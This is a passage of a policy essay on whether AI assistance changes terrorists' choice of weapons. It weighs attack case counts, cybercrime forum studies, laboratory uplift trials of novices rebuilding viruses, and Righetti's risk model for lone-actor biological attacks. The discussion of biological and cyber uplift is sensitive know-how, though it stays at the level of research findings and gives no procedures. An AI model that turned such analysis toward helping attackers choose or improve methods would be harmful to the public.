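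The number of cases is growing, but the growth is hard to interpret. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), by the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Webber, describes a notable rise. A few months earlier, Wells had predicted that AI would appear in more investigations simply because so many people now use chatbots instead of search engines. If a third of young men use a chatbot, we should expect about a third of young male attackers to use one even if it doesn't help them. To show that AI attracts or creates attackers, researchers would have to find that attackers use it more than similar people who aren't planning violence.

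### Whether the visible cases are typical

In all these cases, people used AI to help with guns, bombs, knives, vehicles or drones. The record could be misleading, though, because failed attempts to make a weapon in private are as easy to miss here as in the older databases.

The record so far over-represents attacks that take little preparation, and those are mostly crude. In the research that Righetti cites, lone actors took an average of 1,900 days from their first preparatory act to their arrest. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, only about 1,300 days before Tech Against Terrorism published its count. A lone actor who began preparing on launch day and took the average time would not yet have been arrested when the count came out, though some plots move much faster.

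CBRN plots are also so rare that we should expect few among thirty cases. If 2 per cent of plots normally involve CBRN weapons, roughly in line with START's recent American figures, thirty independent cases would include none about 55 per cent of the time. If AI had tripled the share to 6 per cent, there would still be a 16 per cent chance of seeing none. Finding no CBRN cases in the tracker would therefore be good evidence against a very large shift towards such weapons, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

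Some cases also stay secret. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that information is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. Each might know about part of a CBRN plot and have reasons not to publish what it knows.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because plots that combine AI with CBRN weapons are probably over-represented among those that end in a public arrest. If police arrested someone for making a poison with a chatbot's help, prosecutors would probably mention the chatbot and journalists would certainly report it, whereas nobody may check what a knife attacker had asked one. The scarcity of AI-assisted CBRN plots among public arrests is therefore somewhat more informative, but these arrests still don't reveal plots that are under way or were abandoned unnoticed.

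Juelich's interviews avoid part of the problem, because former members could describe ideas that never led to an attack. Some told her that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to using them. Neither faction has acquired CBRN weapons, according to ADF Magazine. The leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach, and had disagreed more about releasing one than acquiring one. Juelich suggests that such a weapon may appeal to a group as leverage, like "a poor man's nuke". However, mid-level commanders might not have known about a secret weapons project, since Aum's leaders kept most of theirs secret.

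## Does the pattern hold once attackers have AI?

Several researchers expect attackers who use AI to keep to ordinary weapons. Their argument from history has three premises:

1. Most attackers use the simplest method that serves their aim.
2. Their reasons for doing so will survive the arrival of AI.
3. AI helps with simple methods at least as much as with hard ones.

If all three are true, AI will mainly lead to more ordinary attacks, and to more competent ones.

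Olvera concluded from her 2026 interviews with biosecurity practitioners that AI also makes the alternatives to a biological weapon easier, so attackers' choices should stay much the same for now. In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no dramatic rise in highly sophisticated attacks. They also call for regular reassessment because AI is improving quickly.

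Olvera also tries to explain why public discussion sounds more alarmed than the people she interviewed. AI researchers tend to ask how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while practitioners ask what would still stop that person. Practitioners rarely write about the subject in public, so most of the writing comes from advocacy and policy organisations, which have an incentive to emphasise worst cases. This explanation is probably partly right. But practitioners who spent decades learning a skill may overestimate how hard it is to replace, and their laboratory experience gives them little insight into what attackers want.

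### Simple methods that were once new

The record supports the premise that attackers choose simple methods fairly well, despite exceptions such as Aum, which tried to poison individuals when it already knew easier ways to kill them. But methods become simpler over time. Dynamite, a new industrial product in 1867, later became a routine weapon for anarchists. An analyst in 1870 who looked back over past political murders might have found mostly blades and guns and predicted more of the same. That prediction would have missed dynamite, even though attackers were still choosing simple methods.

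Armed drones have followed a similar course. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023, and videos that surfaced in 2025 show its operatives training to do the same. Hezbollah uses drones in its wider military campaigns. A group starting today can also learn from the Colombian guerrillas and Islamic State's West African affiliate.

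Byman and Subrahmanian observe that terrorist groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale, in wide use, or proven by states and companies. For example, attackers could get dynamite that others had made reliable for miners, and drones that others had made reliable for hobbyists and soldiers.

Nobody sells finished biological weapons, which is a good reason not to expect the same with pathogens soon. But an industry could make the necessary skills easier to acquire without selling the weapon. Even the most sceptical people Olvera interviewed for *Tacit Knowledge* thought that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. If that happens, a method that is sophisticated today could become crude, and attackers could adopt it without changing how they choose methods.

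### Whether attackers' reasons survive

Some reasons for using crude means have nothing to do with difficulty. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that even groups as violent as Islamic State would not want a spreading disease to kill their supporters. AI doesn't change that concern, or attackers' wish to choose their victims.

Other attackers, such as Aum's biologists, wanted something worse than a gun or bomb and couldn't make it. Better help would remove part of what held them back. They are a small minority, so the premise could hold for nearly all attackers but not for those who matter most for CBRN weapons.

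Byman and Subrahmanian think the greater danger comes from cults and from people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want it to collapse. Many seek mass casualties and have no supporters to protect. Difficulty may be their main obstacle, though they can also fear failure or copy the last school shooting.

AI may also change who attacks. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), argues that AI creates new grievances, for example by displacing workers and by spreading responsibility for harmful decisions so widely that nobody seems accountable. Two attacks involved new grievances, but the means were crude and similar to those in earlier cases. In April 2026 a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor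 who had supported a data centre.

Veilleux-Lepage also expects a threat from insiders, such as workers whose jobs AI has devalued and AI researchers who feel they have taken part in something wrong. Insiders matter here because their jobs can make a hard method easy, as the anthrax mailer's did if the FBI was right about Ivins. Veilleux-Lepage presents his categories as theory and doesn't predict how many such attacks there will be. Olvera raises the related possibility that economic upheaval could leave more people interested in biological weapons.

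### What AI supplies

AI can help with ordinary attacks. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. But most ordinary attacks require little knowledge, and they often fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or gets the logistics wrong. Hard methods require far more knowledge, so a tool that supplies knowledge should help more with those.

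How much more depends on whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Olvera thinks it mostly isn't. She writes that instructions for the relevant techniques have been public for decades and that attackers lack tacit knowledge. AI can explain a procedure, but it can't supply the materials or years of practice.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes a less reassuring view. It says language models and open-source biology tools can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades to gain, and it calls lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. Byman and Subrahmanian report that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Mentors help with such tasks, but secretive groups like Aum couldn't safely bring one in.

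Scientists have used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, then built them in a laboratory. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that these viruses worked better than the best ones previously known. This is good evidence that AI can design organisms, but much weaker evidence about what novices could do with AI, because trained scientists did the laboratory work.

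One reader of Olvera's essay, who claimed experience of working with DNA, replied that most of this work takes less skill than she suggested. The reader also blamed Aum's failure on "freakish incompetence" that might not recur. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Bleek's account of Aum's bungling supports the point about incompetence. Olvera complains that most tests of AI models measure textbook knowledge and few measure whether people get better results in the laboratory, so neither side has much direct evidence.

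The premise that AI helps simple methods "at least as much" is also ambiguous. Suppose a crude attack works 80 per cent of the time and kills 5 people, while a hard one works 0.1 per cent of the time and kills 1,000. The crude attack kills 4 people on average and the hard one kills 1. AI then raises the crude attack's chance of success to 90 per cent and the hard one's to 1 per cent. The crude attack has gained ten percentage points and the hard one less than one, but the crude attack now kills 4.5 people on average and the hard one kills 10.

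An attacker who wanted the highest expected death toll would now switch to the hard method, but one who feared failure would not, because it still fails 99 times in 100. The argument therefore needs a different premise, that AI does not change how attackers rank methods. This is closer to what Olvera claims, and whether it is true depends on both what attackers want and what AI can do.

### Cybercrime as a test

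Cybercrime offers a way to test whether attackers change what they do when difficult techniques become easier to access. Cybercriminals lose little when an attack fails, so if AI leads any attackers to try more difficult techniques, cybercriminals should be among the first.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for such a change in an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 relevant threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 closely. They later added data up to 10 July 2026.

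Researchers found a lot of interest in AI on criminal forums but little change in technique. Skilled users saved time on routine coding. Beginners got less from AI than from the ready-made scripts already on the forums, partly because they couldn't spot or fix a model's mistakes. In the data up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. AI mainly affected search-engine spam, social media bots and some romance scams, which criminals had already automated heavily. Coding assistants became common on the forums in 2026, but people mostly used them for generic programming and still needed expertise to get anything useful.

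Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied about 373,000 posts and comments on Dread, a dark-web forum, up to January 2026. They grouped its fraud communities into six stages, from building technical skills to laundering the proceeds. Generative AI had spread quickly through the communities where people share knowledge, but had barely spread to those focused on committing fraud and moving the money.

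Both teams studied what people said on open forums, but a criminal who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet, and the most capable groups probably talk elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues reply that real success would normally have produced a visible market in tools and services. This is fair for techniques that criminals can sell, but it doesn't rule out success with techniques they keep to themselves.

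Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests faster change. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen the rise since September. Attackers were using AI agents in software originally built for security testing. These agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

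Google's reports also suggest that techniques are changing too. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) describes the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. In the headline of its November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group said that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

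Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Companies also disagree about how serious the problem is. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms blame AI for a surge in attacks they can't keep up with, while others disagree. The British agency's warning is harder to dismiss because the agency has no security products to sell and plays down the novelty of the attacks.

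Skill still seems to matter for the harder techniques. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the agency's technology chief attributes the faster discovery of flaws to AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Most likely, ordinary criminals are mostly doing familiar things faster and more often, while some skilled ones are starting to do new things.

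That fits the argument from history, but it isn't very reassuring. An exhaustive search for one forgotten password or key used to take a patient expert, and now a cheap program can do it. Attackers can keep choosing the simplest means even as it becomes more dangerous. The forum data also end in July, only two months before the rise that the British agency describes, so even a careful study of how criminals use AI can quickly go out of date.

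Cybercrime is an imperfect guide to violence and could lead us to either underestimate or overestimate AI's effect. Beginners on the forums already had ready-made scripts, so lack of coding skill wasn't holding them back much. Would-be makers of biological weapons have nothing comparable, so AI might change their choices more. But an AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack because the work happens on computers. It can't do the physical work of making a weapon, at least until laboratory robots are far more capable and widely available.

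### More attacks or more deaths

Even if AI mainly produces more ordinary attacks, those attacks may not cause most of the additional harm. If AI increased deaths from ordinary attacks by 10 per cent, about 560 more people would die each year, based on the 2025 death toll. AI would add as many expected deaths by raising the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people by about 0.056 percentage points, or one in 1,800. That change would be too small to detect in the attack record.

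The result depends heavily on how deadly the rare attack would be. If it would kill 10,000 people, AI would have to raise its annual chance by 5.6 percentage points to do as much harm, which is a lot for an event that has never happened. Someone who thinks a terrorist's biological weapon would probably kill thousands can reasonably worry more about bombs and guns, but anyone who thinks it could kill millions can accept every premise of the argument from history and still put biological weapons first.

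Byman and Subrahmanian accept this point. They expect mostly modest changes, but write that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance." But with this reasoning, anyone can make an unlikely disaster look important by imagining a large enough death toll. So people who warn of a catastrophe should have to explain which obstacles AI would remove and why the remaining ones wouldn't stop the attacker.

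### Two warnings from history

Peter Bergen warns against repeating the inflated fears that followed 2001. Exaggerating a threat can do far more harm than wasting research money. After the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters, senior American officials became preoccupied with the idea that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The same fear helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq didn't have. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the civil war that followed. The war also helped create al Qaeda in Iraq, the group that later set off the chlorine bombs.

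Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, warned of the opposite mistake in his preface to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, writing that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". No terrorist has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of such an attack had been 2 per cent every year, there would still have been a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in fifty years. The record also covers attackers who mostly had no AI.

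Bergen takes both warnings seriously. He thinks terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens that earlier militants could not, and he finds the present alarm more credible than the one after 2001 because it comes from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. That is not a strong reason, because dramatic warnings also benefit AI companies by making their technology look powerful to investors, as Hughes and colleagues argue. Evidence about what AI helps people do in practice would be a better reason, just as evidence about what people could do in practice would have been in 2003.

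### Which attackers the argument covers

The argument from history applies best to attackers who mainly want to kill particular victims, frighten the public or get attention, since a gun, knife or vehicle will usually do. It also applies well to impulsive attackers, who are unlikely to persist with a long project however good the advice they get. Armed groups with territory and supporters mostly fit too, although their ordinary attacks now include drones and may soon include other methods that are difficult today. Ordinary cybercriminals also mostly fit, with a similar caveat, because their simplest tools are improving fastest.

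The argument works poorly for people who want mass death for its own sake, people attached to a particular weapon, and insiders whose jobs give them skill and access. It also can't rule out another group like Aum, with money, scientists and the patience to keep trying after years of failure. Such attackers are rare enough that the argument could fail for all of them and still correctly predict nearly every attack.

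## Putting attackers' choices into estimates of AI uplift

Whether attackers switch to harder methods depends partly on how much AI helps with them. Researchers measure that help in uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with only the internet. Applying the results to real attacks also requires knowing who would try and how long they would keep going.

### Uplift trials

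*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. They had to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

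If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do better by at least that much about a quarter of the time, by chance. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, and a secretive attacker wouldn't have that help. They regard the pilot mainly as a way to learn how to run such trials. They also learned that an earlier version of the chatbot, which could speak and watch video, often told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

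*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at the non-profit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

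Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five people without it (6.6 per cent). AI may still have helped a little. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

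Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. For one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, an error that was hard for novices to notice.

The trial's main weakness is its age. Luca Righetti, who helped to run it, notes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. For example, about 40 per cent of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and a more practised user might have got more help from the AI.

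AI has made a larger difference to tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with AI. That is a little more than a threefold rise in accuracy. The paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. AI made no clear difference to long written virology tasks, however. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) puts the number of novices at 57. It also lists two earlier trials by Anthropic, one with 30 experts and one with eight people in a laboratory, neither of which found clear uplift.

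The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The evidence is still thin, since it comes mostly from two trials with different participants and tasks.

AI companies also run small trials before a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one from November 2026 in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, half using the company's Beam model and half using a rival, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Comparing two models is a reasonable check on whether a new release adds to the risk, but it can't show how much more either model helps than a search engine would.

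### Biology tests and newer models

On written tests, AI models now do better than specialists. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model got 52 per cent on a test of 322 practical virology questions, a higher score than any expert who had taken it. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 57 per cent on the same test, against an expert baseline of 22 per cent.

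High scores have not always led to good plans. The same summary says that people who used Mythos Preview in a virology planning trial averaged 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model, and that none of them produced a complete protocol. Even with this improvement, a plan with four critical errors would presumably fail.

The companies themselves have become more worried. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos 5, did not cross its threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR notes in an outside review that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release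 Testing Report* says that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement.

These are informed opinions about what a model could do, not measured success rates. The best measurement in a real laboratory still comes from models that were current in the summer of 2025. Newer models may well do better, but we don't know by how much.

### People who were asked to try

In each of these trials, researchers asked participants to attempt the task. The Active Site participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a timetable of 39 sessions and no reason to fear the police. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions. A trial like this can estimate how many people would succeed if they tried under good conditions, but not how many would try without being asked or when they would give up.

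For the same reason, the 6.6 per cent success rate without AI is not an estimate of the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus. Participants worked on safer stand-ins for only part of the process and did not have to obtain anything in secret.

### Righetti's estimate, worked through

One way to use trial results to estimate deaths is the six-part model of lone-actor epidemics introduced at the start. The table gives Righetti's central values for the four parts that concern attackers, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them. The last two rows are products of the values above them.

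| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could carry out the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year, baseline | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
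| Expected attacks a year, with AI | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The baseline attacks add up to 0.0081 a year. With a 20 per cent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, the annual risk is about 0.16 per cent, close to Righetti's published 0.15 per cent. With AI, the attacks add up to 0.0568 a year and the risk is about 1.1 per cent.

Righetti's summary table labels the operational figures (67 and 26 per cent here) as the share of people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation and the detailed discussion both use them as success rates. The discussion gives specialists better odds because they have more plausible reasons to order what they need. Taking the label literally would put the risk with AI at about 2.7 per cent. The summary table also gives 33 per cent for non-specialists, where the full calculation has 26. Using 33 would raise the result from 1.1 to 1.4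 per cent.

Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the baseline, 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, overlaps a great deal with the interval for the AI scenario, 0.15 to 13 per cent. The reviewers' median rose from 0.1 per cent at baseline (range 0.01 to 1) to 0.6 per cent with AI (range 0.1 to 3.3), so they agree with Righetti that AI would multiply the risk several times over.

In this model, AI also lowers the share of expected attacks by people with the relevant doctorate from about three-quarters to about a fifth. Their share falls even though their own chance of success doubles, because far more people have an ordinary science or engineering degree.

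The AI scenario includes help with operational planning, but the operational success rates stay the same because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI would improve people's planning, but it would also let more people do the laboratory work, and this larger group would be less able on average than the few who could do it before. This may be right, but it is a large assumption, and readers could miss it because the row of success rates doesn't change.

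Righetti does raise the attempt rates of non-specialists, expecting more people to try if they know that AI makes success much more likely. If these rates stayed at their baseline values, the risk with AI would be about 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.1. About two-fifths of the risk in the AI scenario therefore comes from an assumption about attackers' choices that no uplift trial has tested.

The assumption matters this much only because capability rises too. If the attempt rates doubled and nobody became more capable, the risk would rise only from 0.16 to 0.20 per cent. Righetti finds the same kind of interaction at higher values. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if their attempt rate rises to one in a million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

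### How long attackers keep trying

In Righetti's model, an attempt means at least a month of effort. Righetti estimates that about 32 per cent of the people who put in a month would last three months, 16 per cent six months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years. The number of people left roughly halves each time the duration doubles.

The evidence for this is indirect. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists had planned their attacks and checked the results against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. Righetti also used a 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records). The survey's median answers were similar to Righetti's estimates for the first six months and lower after that, with only about 1 per cent lasting two years. Righetti's one-year estimate is very rough, with a range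 of 2 to 30 per cent.

Even a rough estimate helps show where AI assistance would matter. The median respondent in the survey thought a science or engineering graduate would have a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. If we assume nobody succeeds in under three months, we can combine these answers with the perseverance estimate.

| How long people last | Share of those who try | Chance of success | Contribution |
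|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Three to six months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| Six months to a year | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

The total is close to Righetti's baseline of 1 per cent for these graduates. More than half of the total comes from the few who last a year.

Now suppose AI guaranteed success for everyone who lasted a year but did nothing for anyone else. The total would rise to about 8.4 per cent, still short of the 11 per cent in the AI scenario. But if AI gave people who quit within three months a one-in-ten chance of succeeding before they quit, that alone would add almost 7 percentage points. AI therefore has to help people who give up quickly if it is to make a large difference to the number of capable attackers.

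AI could do this by making the work faster. If everyone progressed four times as fast but nobody's eventual odds improved, the total would still rise to just under 4 per cent, because more people would get far enough before giving up. AI might also lead people to keep going. The Active Site participants with AI were more likely to start tasks and got further with them, and early progress may encourage someone who would otherwise have quit. It is unknown whether early progress would keep an attacker going for months.

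The perseverance estimate also suggests that Righetti's AI scenario may be too pessimistic. In the scenario, a trial finds that AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates rebuild a known virus within three months, and Righetti adds the full 10 points to the share of these graduates who could do the laboratory work. But trial participants are expected to stay all three months, and Righetti estimates that only about a third of real attackers would. If only that third gained 10 points, the share would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the annual risk would be about 0.7 per cent even with the doubled attempt rates. This correction may go too far, since people who lasted longer than three months would probably gain more than 10 points.

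The mid-2025 models fell far short of that threshold. In the Active Site trial, the 95 per cent interval for the difference AI made was about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial is only a rough guide because it was a month shorter than the one Righetti imagines and used different tasks. Newer models might do better.

### A choice between two methods

Righetti suggests that future work could link the attempt rate to the chance of success. In an invented example, someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1 per cent chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20 per cent chance. The link might resemble the formula from the discussion of attackers' reasons, chance times value minus cost.

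A simple method has a 60 per cent chance of working, is worth 10 to the attacker if it does, and costs 1:

$$0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$$

A hard method is worth 100 but has only a 2 per cent chance and costs 6:

$$0.02 \times 100 - 6 = -4$$

Without AI, the attacker chooses the simple method. If AI triples the hard method's chance of success from 2 to 6 per cent, that method's score rises to 0, and the attacker still chooses the simple one. If AI raises the chance tenfold, to 20 per cent, the score rises to 14 and the attacker chooses the hard method. The attacker switches once the chance passes 11 per cent, five and a half times the original.

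Another attacker wants mass harm and values the hard method at 400. This attacker also chooses the simple method at first, because the hard one scores only 2. After the chance triples, the hard method scores 18 against 5, and this attacker switches. Both people behaved the same way before AI, so no one could have told from their past attacks which would respond first.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 attackers value the hard method at 100 and the other ten value it at 400. At the original chance of success, nobody tries it. If that chance triples, ten people try it and fewer than one succeeds on average. If it instead rises tenfold, all 1,000 try it and about 200 succeed. The method is just over three times as reliable in the second case as in the first, but a hundred times as many people try it.

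Doubling the attempt rate, as Righetti does, could therefore be far too much or far too little. If AI doesn't help most attackers enough to make them switch, the rate may hardly change. If it helps many of them enough, the rate could much more than double. And if nobody was attempting the method before, doubling the rate still gives zero, even if AI makes the method far better.

Real attackers probably wouldn't switch at an exact threshold, because they don't know the true odds and some would never think of the hard method until somebody else had used it. AI may also improve the simple method. If it raised that method's chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, the first attacker would switch only when the hard method's chance reached 12 per cent, rather than 11. The difference is small because the simple method was already reliable. Halving the hard method's cost from 6 to 3 would matter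 more, since the first attacker would then switch at 8 per cent instead.

People who fear failure would need better odds than these, while a group like Aum Shinrikyo might persist at much worse ones. But unless attackers ignore the odds altogether, attempt rates will depend on capability, differ between attackers and sometimes jump. A risk estimate that uses one fixed attempt rate for everyone could miss the most important effect of a more capable model.

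### Are the inputs just guesses?

Some researchers doubt that anyone can usefully put numbers on this. Peppin and colleagues, for example, regard discussion of AI-assisted biological attacks as speculative in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). Researchers have since run better trials of what AI helps people do, but the trials provide no evidence about who would attempt an attack.

Righetti's attempt rates are especially open to this criticism. For science and engineering graduates, past CBRN cases suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots to assassinate American presidents, another rare form of violence that Righetti used for comparison, suggested about 0.1. Answers in the survey by Williams and colleagues ranged from about 0.01 to 100, and Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question. Righetti settled on 0.03, which is reasonable, but someone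 else could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower from the same evidence.

The other inputs have similar problems. The 20 per cent chance of an epidemic is rounded up from 16 per cent, the product of three judgements. The 11 reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates, so their broad agreement is weaker support than if they had worked independently.

Experts' predictions about the Active Site trial were also poor. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median prediction across all 77 was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent, and the superforecasters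 were closest, with 16 per cent.

Most of these forecasters became slightly less worried or did not change their view when they learned the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, and their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk. This effect is smaller than in Righetti's model, but the forecasters' question also covered laboratory accidents, and helping novice attackers would not make those much more likely.

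Forecasters can learn from a trial because it ends and gives a result, but two decades without an attack would hardly help them tell whether the annual risk was 0.15 per cent or 1.5 per cent.

All this is a good reason to put little trust in the figure of 1 per cent a year, but a weaker reason to leave attackers' choices out of the estimate. An analyst who calls the risk high or low from a trial result alone has also assumed something about how many people would try. An explicit model at least lets other people see that assumption and change it.

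Estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk depend on fewer guesses than estimates of the risk itself, because the main scenario uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same number of deaths with and without AI. With Righetti's central values, AI multiplies the risk by about seven, or by about four if the attempt rates stay fixed.

Even these multiples depend on how the attempt rates differ between groups. Righetti estimates between 0.03 and 3 attempts a year per million people with the relevant doctorate. With the other values unchanged, the low end of that range implies that AI would multiply the total risk by about 17, because nearly all the risk would come from people AI had made capable. The high end implies a multiple of less than three, because specialists would already be the main danger.

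Better data on attempts could narrow this range. If people who lack the ability try as often as people who have it, Righetti's baseline rates imply between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them hopeless. But Righetti used 13 public cases of people pursuing any biological agent between 1993 and 2024, or about one every two and a half years. Either the rates are too high for people with little chance of success, as the choice example would predict, or most attempts never become public. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information are better placed to reduce this uncertainty. Even a rough count from them could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

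## Where safeguards should be placed

Someone planning an attack with a chatbot's help could be stopped at several points. The AI company can train the model to refuse, or limit its strongest model to people it has vetted. It can also look for violent intent across a user's conversations and tell the police. Suppliers can refuse to sell what the attacker needs.

Different safeguards stop different attackers. Training a model to refuse virology questions does not hinder someone planning to use a rifle. Screening DNA orders can stop someone trying to make a virus, whichever AI model they used. Researchers disagree about whether AI companies have put too much effort into preventing the use of weapons that could kill thousands and too little into preventing the attacks people usually carry out.

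### What the companies' frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the levels of capability at which they will add protections. In *Closing the Gap*, an article for the extremism research network GNET, Heath (2026) compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies concentrate on CBRN weapons, powerful explosives, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against human wishes. None treats terrorism as a separate risk area, although OpenAI mentions terrorists among the people who might seek CBRN weapons.

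All three companies forbid terrorism in their usage policies. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 for extremist content, and Anthropic included extremism when its testers tried to misuse Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a poor result on extremism doesn't cross any threshold in the frameworks, so it requires the company to do much less than a poor result on biological weapons would.

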